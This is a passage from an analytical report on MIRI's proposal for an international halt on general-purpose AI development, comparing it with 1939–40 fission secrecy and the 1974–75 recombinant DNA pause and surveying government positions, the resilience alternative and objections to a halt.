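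A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Nobody could easily force a superpower to do this. MIRI considered proposing that all AI chips be destroyed, so that a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. It decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

The agreement has no end date. MIRI suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have shown over several years that they can make AI reliably do what people intend, and once strong controls on misuse are in place. It thinks this could take decades. These conditions leave a lot of room for disagreement, and because changes need consensus, either superpower could keep the halt in place after the other was ready to end it.

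### Keeping fission secret, 1939–40

Physicists faced a similar problem just before the Second World War. In January 1939 they learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, they might start a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted his colleagues to keep such results from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi at first dismissed the idea, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976).

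In early February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that American physicists might ask him to withhold results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own work on fission and didn't mention secrecy. The French waited for another message from Szilard, heard nothing and published their discovery that fission releases neutrons. Szilard's and Fermi's groups at Columbia University had independently found the same thing and had just agreed to delay their own papers.

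Szilard's friends then proposed a compromise. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington agreed.

Joliot's team refused. They disliked secrecy in principle and thought a bomb was many years away. They also feared that others would publish first and that they would lose funding for work on nuclear power. They didn't believe everyone would keep to an agreement proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account from 1945, gives another reason: an American group had published a letter before it joined the agreement. In April the French published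 an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, the figure Szilard most wanted to keep secret.

Publication continued for about a year. In April 1940 Gregory Breit, an American physicist, proposed a committee to review sensitive papers, and journal editors began sending it any they were unsure about. This was still voluntary, but it worked because nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, the *Physical Review*, and its editor cooperated. Fermi's group withheld its finding that pure graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing too many. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured impure graphite and wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable, so the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Publishing the American measurements might have corrected this mistake.

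The secrecy was also noticeable to outsiders. TIME reported during the war that so little new research was open to publication that the *Physical Review* came out once a month instead of twice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

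This effort stopped publication but did not try to stop the research. Physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a reactor was possible, and the US government used the withheld results to build a bomb. Secrecy about AI methods could similarly help one side win a race without slowing the race down.

### The pause on recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

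The pause lasted about seven months, and Berg later wrote that everyone had observed it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety measures matched to the risk. They continued to rule out a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research in the United States, turned these principles into rules in 1976.

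Scientists found the later rules harder to follow once they were competing with each other. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, trying to be the first to copy the rat gene for insulin, used a type of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the story reached the press.

The two precedents differ from an AI halt in several ways:

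| | Fission secrecy | DNA pause | AI halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to cooperate | A few laboratories in a few countries | A small field, largely dependent on public funding | Two rival superpowers, their companies and many outsiders |
| How visible the work was | Hard to see until someone published | Fairly open, and colleagues knew each other's projects | Large training runs are visible, small experiments mostly aren't |
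| What a defector could gain | Scientific credit, funding and eventually a weapon | A few months' lead in research | Large profits and perhaps a military advantage |
| What stopped | Publication | A few kinds of experiment, for seven months | Most work on general-purpose AI, possibly for decades |

The physicists failed to reach an agreement in 1939 even though very few groups were needed for one. Joliot's team believed that laboratories everywhere were doing the same experiment, but only the Columbia group was. Each side therefore overestimated how much it would lose by waiting, and better information might have helped as much as a better argument. AI companies may make the same mistake about their rivals' secret projects.

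The biologists succeeded because they asked for very little. They named the experiments, soon held a meeting to decide what came next, and could go on with most of their other work. This is a good model for a short pause on one dangerous kind of AI experiment, but a much weaker one for a halt with no end date. The 1940 arrangement depended on journal editors, and AI has no equivalent, since researchers can announce results directly, as Jordan did with Muon on X.

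### Where governments stand

No major government has proposed a field-wide halt. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, came closest to proposing a global system of control at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) says countries could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

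The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries need common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A halt would need the same methods, so his framework could be a first step towards one, although he didn't call for a halt. The summit's participants also wanted shared regional pools of chips for poorer countries. A few large pools would be easy to inspect, but sending the same chips to hundreds of small buyers would make a later halt much harder.

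On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. An agreement to halt would have to include the United States, China, Google and Meta, none of which signed.

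President Trump has sent mixed signals about AI regulation. In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation". The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that the agreement he reached with AI executives in September relies mainly on self-regulation. It adds that the heads of Nvidia and Meta, unlike the executives who have called for a slowdown, want to go ahead at full speed.

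China's government sounds more worried, but it isn't offering to stop either. Its planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it makes talks seem more plausible than they did a year ago.

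### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should instead reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to transform society, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what the models can do.

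Resilience has a clear advantage if methods are bound to spread. Better-protected hospitals and power grids would withstand attacks whoever had the strongest model, without needing rival governments to agree to anything. MIRI replies that some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, are much cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defenders win in the end, attackers may have better tools for the first few months. No amount of computer security would help much against a superintelligence that people couldn't control.

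Much of this disagreement is about how fast AI could cause harm. Businesses and governments will have time to adapt if AI's effects depend on years of adoption, but they might not if a model could do catastrophic damage soon after training. The two approaches are compatible, though, and a temporary halt would give people more time to build defences.

### Objections to a halt

Many people object that a halt would concentrate power. Under MIRI's draft, two governments could track researchers, inspect private data centres and decide what everyone else may train. MIRI acknowledges that governments could abuse these powers, but argues that the alternative is worse because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, possibly fewer than ten people at one company, would have unrivalled power. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but weaker if it is decades away, because the halt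 would then concentrate power now to prevent a concentration that may never happen.

A halt would also protect the companies already ahead, because they could keep selling their existing models while nobody else could train a competitor. Governments could control prices or require the companies to give others access, but this would give those governments even more power over AI.

Another objection is that a halt would harm science. MIRI says it dislikes restricting research and wants the ban to be as narrow as possible, with exceptions for medicine and other specific uses, but it admits that the ban might have to be fairly broad within AI. Muon works on images as well as text, and transformers are useful for studying proteins, so a ban on better general methods would slow some harmless work. Researchers could still apply existing methods, which have plenty of unexplored uses. But patients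 who would have benefited from a better model would have to wait, perhaps for decades. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is without a halt.

Critics also warn that a ban would drive research underground, where nobody could check whether it was safe. Some research probably would continue in secret, as some Bitcoin mining did in China. But a secret project would have fewer people and couldn't openly recruit or buy chips. It would also get no new ideas from published papers, which most developers depend on. MIRI expects that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

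That reply is more convincing for companies than for governments. Managers who hid a training run would risk prison, and their company could hardly sell the model afterwards. An intelligence agency could use its model secretly and hire researchers who had lost their jobs because of the halt. The projects that continued might then be the ones with the most military aims and the least outside scrutiny. Inspections of military sites would reduce this danger, but governments would be less willing to accept them than any other part of the agreement.
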